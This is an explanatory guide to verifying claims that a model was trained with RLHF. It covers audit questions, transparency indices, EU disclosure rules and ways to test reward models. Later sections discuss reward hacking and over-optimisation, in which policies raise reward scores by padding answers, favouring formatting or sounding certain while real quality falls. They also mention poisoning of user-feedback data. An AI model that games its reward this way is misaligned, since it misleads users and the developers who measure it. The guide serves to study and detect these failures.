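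One should ask the team for the reward model's file, because a graph labelled "rewards" does not prove that a reward model exists. DPO software often uses that label for β times the log ratio from the DPO loss, logged separately for preferred and rejected answers. These numbers come from the policy's own probabilities, not from a separate reward model.

### Did the model write answers during training?

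One should ask the team whether the model wrote answers during training. The question has to specify "during" because many methods use answers that a model wrote before training began. If the model wrote none during training, the rows of the training data show which method the team used. One answer per prompt means supervised fine-tuning, and a preferred and a rejected answer for each prompt mean ordinary DPO.

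If the team says yes, the next question is what the software did with each new answer. Using each answer's score to update the policy suggests reinforcement learning, keeping only the best answers suggests rejection sampling, and pairing preferred answers with rejected ones suggests online DPO.

The training configuration should contain settings for generating text, such as the number of answers per prompt and their maximum length. The team should also have a log of the answers generated during the run, with their scores. A reviewer can ask to see answers to similar prompts from the start, middle and end of training.

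For reinforcement learning, one should also ask for plots of the average reward and the KL divergence from the starting model at each step. The KL divergence should begin near zero, because the policy is still the same as the starting model, and then rise. If it begins well above zero, the team may have resumed an earlier run or measured divergence from a different model. If it stays at zero, the policy never changed.

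*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) notes that learning curves are common in reinforcement learning papers, but RLHF papers often give only a final accuracy. A paper without learning curves is therefore no reason for suspicion, though a team that ran the training should still be able to find them.

### Which version do users get?

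Teams save many versions of a model, and the one they release isn't always the last one or, as with text-davinci-002, the one described in a paper. A team may have a good reason to release a version from before reinforcement learning, for example if that training made the model worse at following exact instructions. The team can then truthfully say it applied RLHF during the project, even though the released model was not trained with it.

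To check which saved model users get, one can ask the team for a list of the models saved at each stage and the deployment record that names the file handling users' requests. One can then compare the files' checksums, which are short codes calculated from their contents. If two checksums match, the files are almost certainly identical. If none match, the team may only have compressed the weights to make the model cheaper to run.

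In that case, one can compare answers by sending twenty prompts to the live assistant and to each saved model, with the same instructions and random sampling turned off. If the live assistant gives the same answer as the reinforcement learning model on 17 prompts and as the SFT model on 4, it is probably running the reinforcement learning model. A perfect match is unlikely because small numerical differences between computers can change occasional words.

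### Checking that the numbers fit together

Each record may look fine and still belong to a different training run. For supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO, a simple formula links them:

training steps = examples × epochs / batch size

The batch size is the number of examples the software processes before each update. A team that trained for two epochs on 5,000 examples in batches of 32 should have about 313 steps in its log. If the log ends at step 60, the model trained on at most 1,920 examples, unless the software packed several short examples into one. The team may also have stopped early because the answers were no longer improving, so one should ask before concluding that the claim is false.

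Dates are even easier to check. A team that received its comparisons in June can't have used them to train a model it released in May.

### What a team can show if its data is confidential

A team can answer all five questions without revealing any customer's text or model weights. Its contract with an annotation company may forbid publishing the comparisons, but the team can usually still say that annotators saw two answers and chose one. It can also show a good deal of evidence:

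| Record | What may be confidential | What the team can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Sample rows | Customers' messages, the vendor's data | Column names, row counts, and rows with the text replaced |
| Annotator instructions | Unpublished company policies | The page describing the task, with its date |
| Training configuration | Data sources and carefully tuned settings | The method, the starting model, and whether the run loads a reward model |
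| Reward and KL curves | Usually very little | Both curves in full |
| Saved models | The weights | Checksums, and live answers to prompts that the visitor chooses |

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) argues that companies can often describe their safety measures without revealing enough for others to copy them. When they can't, it suggests private disclosure to auditors. An auditor could read the original rows and publish only the answers to the five questions. The team could also give the auditor a checksum of the dataset now, so that the auditor can check in a later dispute whether the file is the same.

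A refusal to show records isn't evidence that a claim is false. It just leaves the claim unconfirmed.

### "RLHF on 5,000 examples"

In this invented conversation, a housing association wants to buy an assistant that answers tenants' questions. The supplier advertises "RLHF on 5,000 examples" in its brochure, so the buyer phones the supplier's engineer.

The engineer says they started from an open chat model and gives its exact version. The buyer then asks what a person did for one of the 5,000 examples. The engineer explains that a housing officer read a tenant's question and the model's draft reply, then corrected the draft until it was fit to send. About 1,900 drafts needed no changes. The team saved the final replies and overwrote the drafts. There was no reward model, the model wrote no answers during training, and the product uses the version from the end of training.

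The buyer asks for the configuration and three rows of the training data with tenants' names removed. Each row has a question, one reply and an officer's staff number. The configuration specifies the same starting model, two epochs and supervised fine-tuning.

The supplier had fine-tuned a chat model on corrected answers. It is easy to see how this became "RLHF", because people had read the model's answers and given feedback on them. One could even argue that the 1,900 approved drafts fit the broad use of the term, since people judged those answers good enough to train on. But the model never learned which drafts the officers had rejected, and the training included no reinforcement learning. The buyer suggests a different sentence for the brochure:

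> We fine-tuned an open chat model on 5,000 replies to tenants. Housing officers corrected 3,100 of the model's drafts and approved the other 1,900 unchanged.

The supplier may well prefer this version, because customers learn from it that people who know about housing read every reply. If the team keeps the drafts next time, it can pair each one with its correction and try DPO.

### "We applied RLHF to 20,000 preferences"

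In a second invented conversation, a legal publisher has built an assistant for its editors. A slide for the board contains the claim above, and a colleague from the risk department asks the engineer to help her get the wording right. Asking for help is a better opening than "Is it really RLHF?", which could prompt the engineer to defend the slide.

The team started from an open base model and fine-tuned it on the publisher's own guides. When the colleague asks what a person saw in one labelling task, the engineer says that nobody looked at most of the pairs of answers. Two editors wrote a page of criteria, and a large language model used it to choose between the two answers in a pair. The editors then judged 300 of the pairs without seeing the model's choices, and their choices matched the model's on 261.

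When the colleague asks about a reward model, the engineer opens a graph headed "rewards" that shows a steadily rising line. The colleague asks which file contains the reward model. The graph comes from the DPO software, and there is no such file because DPO doesn't train a separate reward model. The fine-tuned model wrote all 40,000 answers before DPO began and wrote no more during training.

The rows confirm this. One column gives the name of the judging model, and the times show that it made all 20,000 choices in three hours. The configuration specifies DPO, and the checksum of the final saved model matches that of the deployed one. The new slide reads:

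> We trained the assistant with DPO on 20,000 pairs of answers from an earlier version. A language model chose the better answer in each pair, using criteria written by our editors. In a check of 300 pairs, the editors agreed with 87% of its choices.

This is DPO on AI feedback, so it isn't RLHF even in the broad sense. The editors' check doesn't change that, since it only tested the labels. Even if the team had replaced the 39 disputed labels with the editors' choices, the other 19,961 would still have come from the judging model. The mistake on the original slide was understandable, because the file contained "preferences" and the software reported "rewards". The 87% has a margin of error of about four points, and it is worth keeping on the slide because it gives the board some idea of how far to trust the judging model.

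### What the published lists add

Casper and colleagues propose eleven items that companies using RLHF should disclose to the public or to auditors. Five concern human feedback:

- the pretraining process and its data
- how the company selected and trained its annotators
- how it chose the examples for them to judge
- the type of feedback, such as comparisons or scores
- its quality checks, including how consistent annotators were with each other

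Two questions cover the reward model's loss function, including how it treats disagreement, and the reward model's test results. Another covers the evaluation of the policy. The last three cover audits, expected risks, and plans for monitoring the model and correcting failures after release.

This list is meant to expose risks in a system already known to use RLHF, so it doesn't cover whether the model wrote answers during training or which version the company released. Casper and colleagues use "RLHF" only for methods that combine human feedback, a reward model and optimisation of the policy, and they discuss DPO among the alternatives. A team that only ran DPO would discover that the list doesn't fit when it reached the item on the reward model's loss function, because it would have no reward model.

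The list is more useful once the team's answers to the five questions have shown what it did. The supplier in the first conversation could truthfully say that people had corrected 3,100 drafts and still not know whether two housing officers would have made the same corrections. Asking about the items on selecting people and checking their consistency would reveal this.

Lambert and colleagues ask more open-ended questions about reward models. Some are research problems that no single team could answer, such as how many people it takes to represent a population. Others are practical, such as who does the labelling, whether professional annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and whether the model's behaviour changed as the instructions intended. They also ask whether reward and accuracy peaked at the same point in training, which a team can answer only if it kept the training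 curves for both.

One suggested form of documentation is the Reward Report, which developers of a reinforcement learning system keep updating as they revise its training and goals. This would help especially with deployed versions, because a model card written at launch can soon be out of date.

Both lists date from 2023, and Casper and colleagues assume that the judges are people, which a team in 2026 has to state explicitly.

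### What outsiders can learn

Someone who can't question the team has to rely on what the company publishes. A system card or model card, which developers release to describe a model, may cover the training in one sentence, such as this invented one: "After pretraining, we used a range of techniques, including human feedback, to make the model helpful and safe." This gives the starting point, but the feedback could be answers people wrote, comparisons between answers, or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The sentence doesn't mention a reward model or describe what happened during training. It would be accurate for both InstructGPT and text-davinci-002.

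The best measure of how much companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have published since 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, but the drop is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made several others stricter.

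Three indicators cover data that people made for the company: where it came from, what instructions the workers received, and how the company treated them, including pay and location. They are among twelve indicators on acquiring data, and companies met 31% of the twelve on average. IBM met all twelve, OpenAI met one, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none. Bommasani (2025) reports in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that most or all developers were opaque about data labour in both earlier rounds.

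A point for one of these indicators doesn't guarantee that the public can read the instructions. A company can generally still earn the point by explaining clearly that it lacks the information because another party holds it, or that a contract forbids disclosure.

Roughly half of the companies disclosed the stages of training and each stage's objective, which would be enough to tell supervised fine-tuning from reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues report that this share has fallen since the earlier editions. Meta, for example, stopped disclosing both, along with its instructions for creating data. It published a detailed report on Llama 2 in 2023 but released no technical report for Llama 4, as Stanford University (2025) notes. Google published a model card and report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments.

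The scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4. These models are now old, so the scores are better evidence of companies' disclosure habits that year than of what is public about any current model.

The Index also shows that asking helps. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified, corrected or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. For 59% of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that had prepared their own reports scored any points. Some of this gap exists because companies that agree to write a report are already more open. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

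The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. If they are right, a buyer is more likely to get answers than a member of the public.

Companies do have reasons for withholding details. Google told the Index that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods. Answering the five questions doesn't require such figures. Google also argued that details about training data could help someone poison it by planting harmful examples. Learning that annotators chose between two answers wouldn't help an attacker much, but the concern is more serious for feedback from users, because an attacker who knew which clicks the company trains on could produce those clicks deliberately. Casper and colleagues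 want companies that collect feedback through a public product to explain how they guard against this, and an auditor is the right person to receive that explanation.

### What European regulators can ask for

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must include in their technical documentation. They must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model was designed to optimise for. They must also give the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, and how they obtained and selected them. For the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, developers must also describe how they adapted the model through alignment and fine-tuning.

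A full answer to these points would settle most of the five questions. The answer on "what the model optimises for", for instance, should show whether there was a reward model. But Annex XI doesn't specifically require a developer to describe what a person saw in a labelling task. A developer could therefore write "preference data" without saying whether people or a model made the choices, and a regulator would have to ask.

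The developer must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request, but the public has no right to see it. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model a shorter set of information, which covers the type and origin of the training data but not the training methods. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

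The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, turns the list into a standard form that marks which items are for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. It encourages developers to consider publishing some or all of what they record, but cannot require them to. Of the 13 companies in the Index, seven had signed the whole code by the end of 2025 and xAI had signed part of it. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and AI21 Labs had not signed, although the Act still applies to any model they offer in the EU.

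The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the code. Wan and colleagues expect this requirement to make companies more open about their data in later editions of the Index. The duties took effect in August 2025, with penalties due to follow a year later, so the 2025 scores came too early to show an effect.

These duties mainly apply to companies that develop large general-purpose models. A firm that fine-tunes one of these models on 5,000 corrected replies will usually have no such documentation to file, so its customers will have to ask the firm directly.

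## Is the reward model good enough to train against?

Reinforcement learning makes the policy produce more of whatever the reward model scores highly, so a flaw that affects a few test comparisons can end up in every answer. A team can look for most such flaws before training, at a small fraction of the run's cost.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

Teams usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out from training. The model scores both answers in a pair and is right if it gives the annotator's choice the higher score, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

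The accuracy figure means little unless the team split its data properly. Keeping all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split stops the reward model from relying on remembered answers, but it leaves the same annotators on both sides. Suppose one annotator loves bullet points and made a third of the choices. A reward model that learns to favour bullet points will predict her other choices well, which raises its accuracy even though it has only learned her taste. So the team should also hold out all the choices made by some of the annotators.

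Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward model could predict the choices of new annotators. They split their annotators into five groups and, for each group, trained a reward model on the other four and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4% on annotators whose choices were in the training data and 69.6 ± 0.9% on the others, so the reward models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over guessing. But all the annotators had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions, so the small gap is only weak evidence that the reward model could predict what customers wanted.

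A ten-point gap would be a reason to hire more annotators, because more choices from the current annotators would mostly teach the reward model their habits.

### The highest accuracy possible

An accuracy of 72% sounds poor, but disagreement between annotators limits what any reward model can reach. For a given pair, let q be the share of annotators who would choose the more popular answer. The best that a reward model can do is to give that answer the higher score, and it then matches one annotator's label with probability q. If all pairs are equally hard, q is the same for each, and 1 − q takes the place of the error rate e in the earlier formula for agreement. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement then means that q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726, so

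q = (1 + √(2 × 0.726 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.84

The best possible accuracy is then about 84%.

Now suppose that each pair is either unanimous or a coin toss, and let s be the unanimous share. Two annotators agree on all the unanimous pairs and on half of the coin tosses:

s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.726

This makes s about 45%. A perfect reward model also gets right all the unanimous pairs and half of the coin tosses, so its accuracy is the same 72.6%. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives an accuracy limit between 72.6% and 84%.

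InstructGPT's 72.4% may therefore be almost as high as possible, or 11 points below the maximum. A third label on each pair would not show which, because the chance that three annotators agree follows from the chance that two do. A fourth label would help, because four annotators should split evenly on about 11% of pairs if all pairs are equally hard, and on about 21% if every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss. Labelling 400 pairs four times each is enough to distinguish the two cases.

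An accuracy figure far above the limit needs checking. Suppose a team reports 91% accuracy and its annotators agree on 73% of pairs. The test set may contain copies of training prompts (leakage). Or the test pairs may be easier than the pairs used to measure agreement, for instance because the team kept only the choices marked "much better" or paired good answers with deliberately spoiled ones. The team may also have decided labels by majority vote, which raises the limit. Only leakage is a mistake, but a reward model that can spot a spoiled answer may still fail to choose between two decent ones.

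*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of easy pairs. It tested language models as judges on several sets of pairs. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 92.0% of pairs from a benchmark where one answer is clearly better, but on only 62.7% of pairs from a set of ordinary human preferences. No model tested reached 70% on the second set. Disagreement between people probably explains much of the difference, but most of the judges also had not been trained on those people's choices.

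### Long answers and bullet points

Annotators often prefer the longer answer, sometimes because it contains more and sometimes because it looks more thorough. A reward model can therefore score well on held-out comparisons by favouring longer answers, but this stops working once the policy learns to pad its answers.

To test for this, a team can sort its held-out pairs by length. The figures below are invented.

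| Test pairs | Number | Reward model right | "Pick the longer answer" right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer clearly longer | 1,100 | 88% | 100% |
| Lengths within 10% of each other | 300 | 57% | 52% |
| Preferred answer clearly shorter | 600 | 44% | 0% |
| All | 2,000 | 70% | 63% |

The reward model's overall accuracy is 70%, only seven points higher than a rule that needs no reward model. When the answers are about equally long, the reward model is barely more accurate than guessing. If annotators agree with each other on 72% of those 300 pairs, the reward model has learned much less than its overall accuracy suggests.

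With few pairs of equal length, a team can use all the pairs and fit a curve instead:

log odds that the reward model is right = b₀ + b₁ × (length of preferred answer − length of the other)

At equal length the last term is zero, so the accuracy is σ(b₀). *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies this method to five reward models. On a test about utilitarianism, all five favoured the longer text, and ten extra tokens multiplied a text's odds of being preferred by between two and four. Yet their accuracy at equal length was within three percentage points of their raw accuracy. A reward model can therefore favour longer text even though this preference explains very little of its accuracy.

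Simple correlations are harder to interpret. *PIKA* (2025) reports that a reward model gave its top score to the longest of five answers on 30.8% of 5,000 prompts, and concludes that length is not the main factor in the scores. That seems right, but picking at random would select the longest answer 20% of the time, and the figure doesn't show whether the longer answers were also better.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, separated the effect of length from that of correctness. For each school maths question they took a wrong answer, a correct one of similar length (both about 170 to 180 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct one, averaging 477 words. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. A model from 2023 did no better than chance when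 the correct answer was short, but usually preferred it when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected. A team should therefore check for length bias in both directions.

The same experiments found a bias against expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, reward model accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A policy trained against such a reward model would learn to sound certain.

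Formatting is easier to test because software can remove it without changing the words. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, deleted formatting from 18,537 answers and scored them again. Removing headers and bold type lowered the score by 0.17 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03. Removing all three lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. A team that tests one feature at a time can therefore badly underestimate how much reward the policy can gain from formatting.

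These biases are hard to fix. In an October 2025 study of shortcuts, Ye and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and sycophancy. When they trained another model with a penalty on such correlations, all three correlations fell close to zero. They also report results on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of right and wrong answers. The right answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in hard pairs.

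| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6 | 67.1 | 34.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Trained with the penalty | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 |

Even with the penalty, the reward model was right less than half the time on hard pairs. This can happen because length and reward may be uncorrelated across all answers to all prompts while length still affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues warn that length corrections in general can have this problem. A team that says it has removed length bias should show the result within such pairs.

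### What the benchmarks measure

A team can also run its reward model on a public benchmark. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, has 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests that no earlier benchmark had used. Five of its six areas are factual accuracy, following precise instructions, maths, safety and staying on topic. In these five, the reward model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%.

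The sixth, called Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and gives right answers such as "red" and "green" similar scores. If it scored one right answer much higher than the others, reinforcement learning would train the policy to give that answer every time.

The highest score in the paper is 84.1, by the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, and Fein and colleagues still listed that model as the leader in March 2026. The model scored 98.4 on staying on topic but only 66.3 on precise instructions, so a model with a high average can still be weak at what a particular product needs. Some papers report higher results because they test one wrong answer at a time. If its errors were independent, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would rank the right answer above all three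 wrong ones only 73% of the time.

Some newer benchmarks are narrower. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a reward model can follow the preferences of individual users, and *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on long counselling conversations.

### How well benchmark scores predict the result of training

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose, though that quality was scored automatically rather than by people.

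Benchmark scores had a much weaker link to results after reinforcement learning. Reward models that matched the policy's origin and training prompts gave similar results after PPO, although their scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. The mismatched Llama-based models described earlier scored higher but did worse. Above a moderate score, a few more points on the benchmark are therefore a poor reason to choose one reward model over another.

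Other comparisons give an even less reassuring picture:

- *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.
- While building Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues also found that a higher RewardBench score did not always lead to a better policy. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model pushed the policy towards longer answers, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable.
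- *Personalized RewardBench* predicts the ranking of policies after PPO better than two rival benchmarks do, but its rank correlation is still only 0.37, where 1 would be perfect.
- *PRMB* reports rank correlations of 0.70 for itself and 0.63 for RewardBench 2 with the quality of selected counselling replies. The p-values imply that only about nine reward models took part, so this difference means little.

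Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving on other tests with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B.

The written reasons for the two models' verdicts suggest why. On HelpSteer3 pairs, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a reason that didn't identify what made the answer better, such as praising a bulleted list when the answer was better because it was kinder. For Qwen3-14B the figure was 40%. Another language model judged the reasons, and two reward models are too few to establish a rule, but reading fifty of these reasons is an easy check. Ordinary reward models can't be checked this way because they output only a number.

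Accuracy is still useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that, of the measures the 2024 study compared, accuracy on human preferences best predicted training outcomes. A team should use a leaderboard to shortlist reward models, then measure their accuracy on prompts and answers like those in its own training run.

### Why the spread of scores matters

Suppose two reward models rank four answers in the same order. One scores them 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and the other scores them 1.03, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00. If that order is correct, both have perfect accuracy, but the second rewards the policy barely more for writing the best answer than for writing the worst.

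*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that a policy improves slowly when the reward model gives similar scores to the policy's own answers to a prompt, however accurate the reward model is. The paper's lower bound on the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount grows tenfold when the variance of those scores falls to a thousandth of its earlier value.

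They also tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained five reward models on different shares of on-policy pairs, and built a sixth by squeezing the stand-in's scores together without changing their order. Here are three of the six:

| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
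|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the correlation between variance and true improvement was 0.83. For accuracy on the policy's own answers it was −0.28, though the artificial sixth model has a large effect on that figure. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

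As the second row shows, a team that tested this reward model only on other models' answers would have reported 76% accuracy, but it was right on only 59% of the answers it would have to score in training.

A reward model whose scores vary widely can still be a poor one to train against. Razin and colleagues trained policies against four public reward models. Training against the one with the highest variance raised its own scores the most but did not produce the best policies, because that reward model was inaccurate. Multiplying every score by ten also multiplies the variance by a hundred without making the reward model better, so a team must put two reward models on the same scale before comparing their variances.

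GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores the size of the updates, but it magnifies noise too, as with the greetings in Spanish.

### Forecasting what the policy will learn

Scores on the current policy's answers can also show what a change to the reward model will do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and scored them with the old and new reward models. They then calculated, for each feature f, such as the number of headers:

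forecast ∝ average over prompts of Cov(f, new score − old score)

The covariance is positive if, among answers to the same prompt, those with more headers gain more from the change. The policy should then learn to write more headers.

They fixed their forecasts before running any reinforcement learning. In the main analysis, the forecasts gave the right direction for all 20 changes on which the six starting policies agreed. That analysis excludes two of the eight edited reward models, with which the policy's answers grew out of control. Forecasts of the gap between the reward model's scores and those of stronger judges were less accurate. They ranked the changes almost correctly over the first 30 steps, but by step 200 the order had reversed for the experimental edits. A team can use the method to catch an obvious problem before training, and should repeat it at later checkpoints.

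### The best-of-n test

The most direct check before reinforcement learning is to have people judge the answers the reward model scores highest. The policy generates n answers to each of several hundred prompts, and the reward model scores them. People then compare the top-scored answer with an additional answer sampled at random from the policy, without knowing which is which. If they choose the top-scored answer only half the time, the reward model is no better than chance at picking answers.

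With n = 16, an ideal reward model's choice would be better than the random answer 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time. Annotators who mislabel 16% of pairs would lower the recorded win rate to about 80%. With 400 prompts, the margin of error is up to five points.

Picking the best of n is also a mild form of optimisation, and a team can calculate its KL divergence from the policy. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A random answer is equally likely to be anywhere on this scale. For the top-scored answer to be at u, the other n − 1 must all be below it, so its probability density is n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average log of that density for selected answers:

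KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the selected answers. The result is exact if no two answers tie and an upper bound if some do. For n = 16 it is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

Reinforcement learning can go much further. The 100-token answer used earlier to illustrate the KL penalty had a log ratio of about 50. To reach an average of 50 nats by selection, n would have to be about 10²². It therefore makes sense to run the test at several values of n and look at the trend, as in this invented case:

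| | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL bound, in nats | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Win rate with reward model A | 62% | 69% | 73% |
| Win rate with reward model B | 60% | 61% | 51% |

Reward model A passes. People prefer the answers it picks from the current policy's samples to random ones, and the preference grows as it picks from more samples. That justifies a first training run but doesn't guarantee that the run will go well. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model whose scores are close together can pass and still train the policy slowly. The team should also compare the lengths of the picked and random answers, since annotators may have the same bias toward long answers as the reward model.

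Reward model B would have looked usable to a team that tested only n = 4. At n = 64, its highest-scored answers are no better than random ones, which suggests that it gives its highest scores to something people don't value. Before training the policy, the team should read the top-scored answers at n = 64, where the fault is probably easiest to see, and collect comparisons that penalise it. If a reward model's result is instead near 50% at every n, the policy's answers may just be too alike, which low annotator agreement would reveal.

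## Did the training improve the answers or only the score?

Reinforcement learning nearly always raises the reward model's score, because the algorithm is built to optimise it. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the answers got better. For good evidence, a team has to measure something the training did not optimise, usually whether people prefer the trained model's answers to those of an earlier model.

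### A model in place of the people

Tracking true quality throughout training would require people to judge answers from dozens of checkpoints in each of many runs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by treating scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as true quality. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of the pairs to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model.

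At first both scores rose. Later the gold score fell while the proxy's score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β · log d)

α sets how fast quality improves early on, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β). The whole gain is gone at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. Both curves are flat near the top, so a team that trains slightly too long loses little quality, but one that trains far too long can end up with a worse model than it started with.

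Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. However, KL values are not comparable between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement, so a divergence that is dangerous for best-of-n may be harmless for PPO.

Some of the proxy's errors are random, so picking answers with high scores partly means picking errors that happen to raise the score. Under simple assumptions about the noise, this makes the real gain in quality smaller than the gain in score, but never makes quality drop. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

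More comparisons raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially, but training a proxy for four epochs on the same comparisons made no difference. The threshold of 2,000 comes from experiments with GPT-3 models and one mixture of tasks, so it isn't a reliable minimum today.

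The KL penalty made the run settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so its effect was like that of stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

A gold reward model also can't reproduce the mistakes people make. If annotators choose answers that only look right, the gold standard is wrong, and this experiment could not detect that.

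### What later experiments change

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. With M comparisons, this peak closely followed

a + b · √(log M)

On this curve, going from 100,000 comparisons to 200,000 yields about three quarters as much improvement as going from 600 to 1,200, but requires 100,000 more comparisons instead of 600. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M fits almost equally well, and the practical conclusion is the same. The trend held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

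Aouad and colleagues' theory also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. They tested selection from a fixed policy's answers, without human labels or policy training, so the rule is a reason for caution rather than a setting to copy into a PPO run.

DPO skips the separate reward model, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that it degrades in a similar way at high KL. The survey also cites work in which retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons over repeated rounds of RLHF slowed over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

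Quality doesn't always rise and then fall, either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring answers never lowers quality. It cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and others in which quality could improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

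*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal questions in which the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a small KL does not guarantee that training has done no harm. On a larger test of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and fixed only 4 of the original's mistakes. Its answers were 86 words longer and contained much more legal phrasing and many more citations.

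### Reading reward, KL and human ratings together

In this invented run, a team saved five versions of its policy and had people compare each with the SFT model on 400 prompts.

| Step | Reward score | KL, nats per answer | Average length | Win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 160 words | 50% |
| 500 | 0.8 | 4 | 175 words | 60% |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 10 | 200 words | 66% |
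| 2,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 310 words | 63% |
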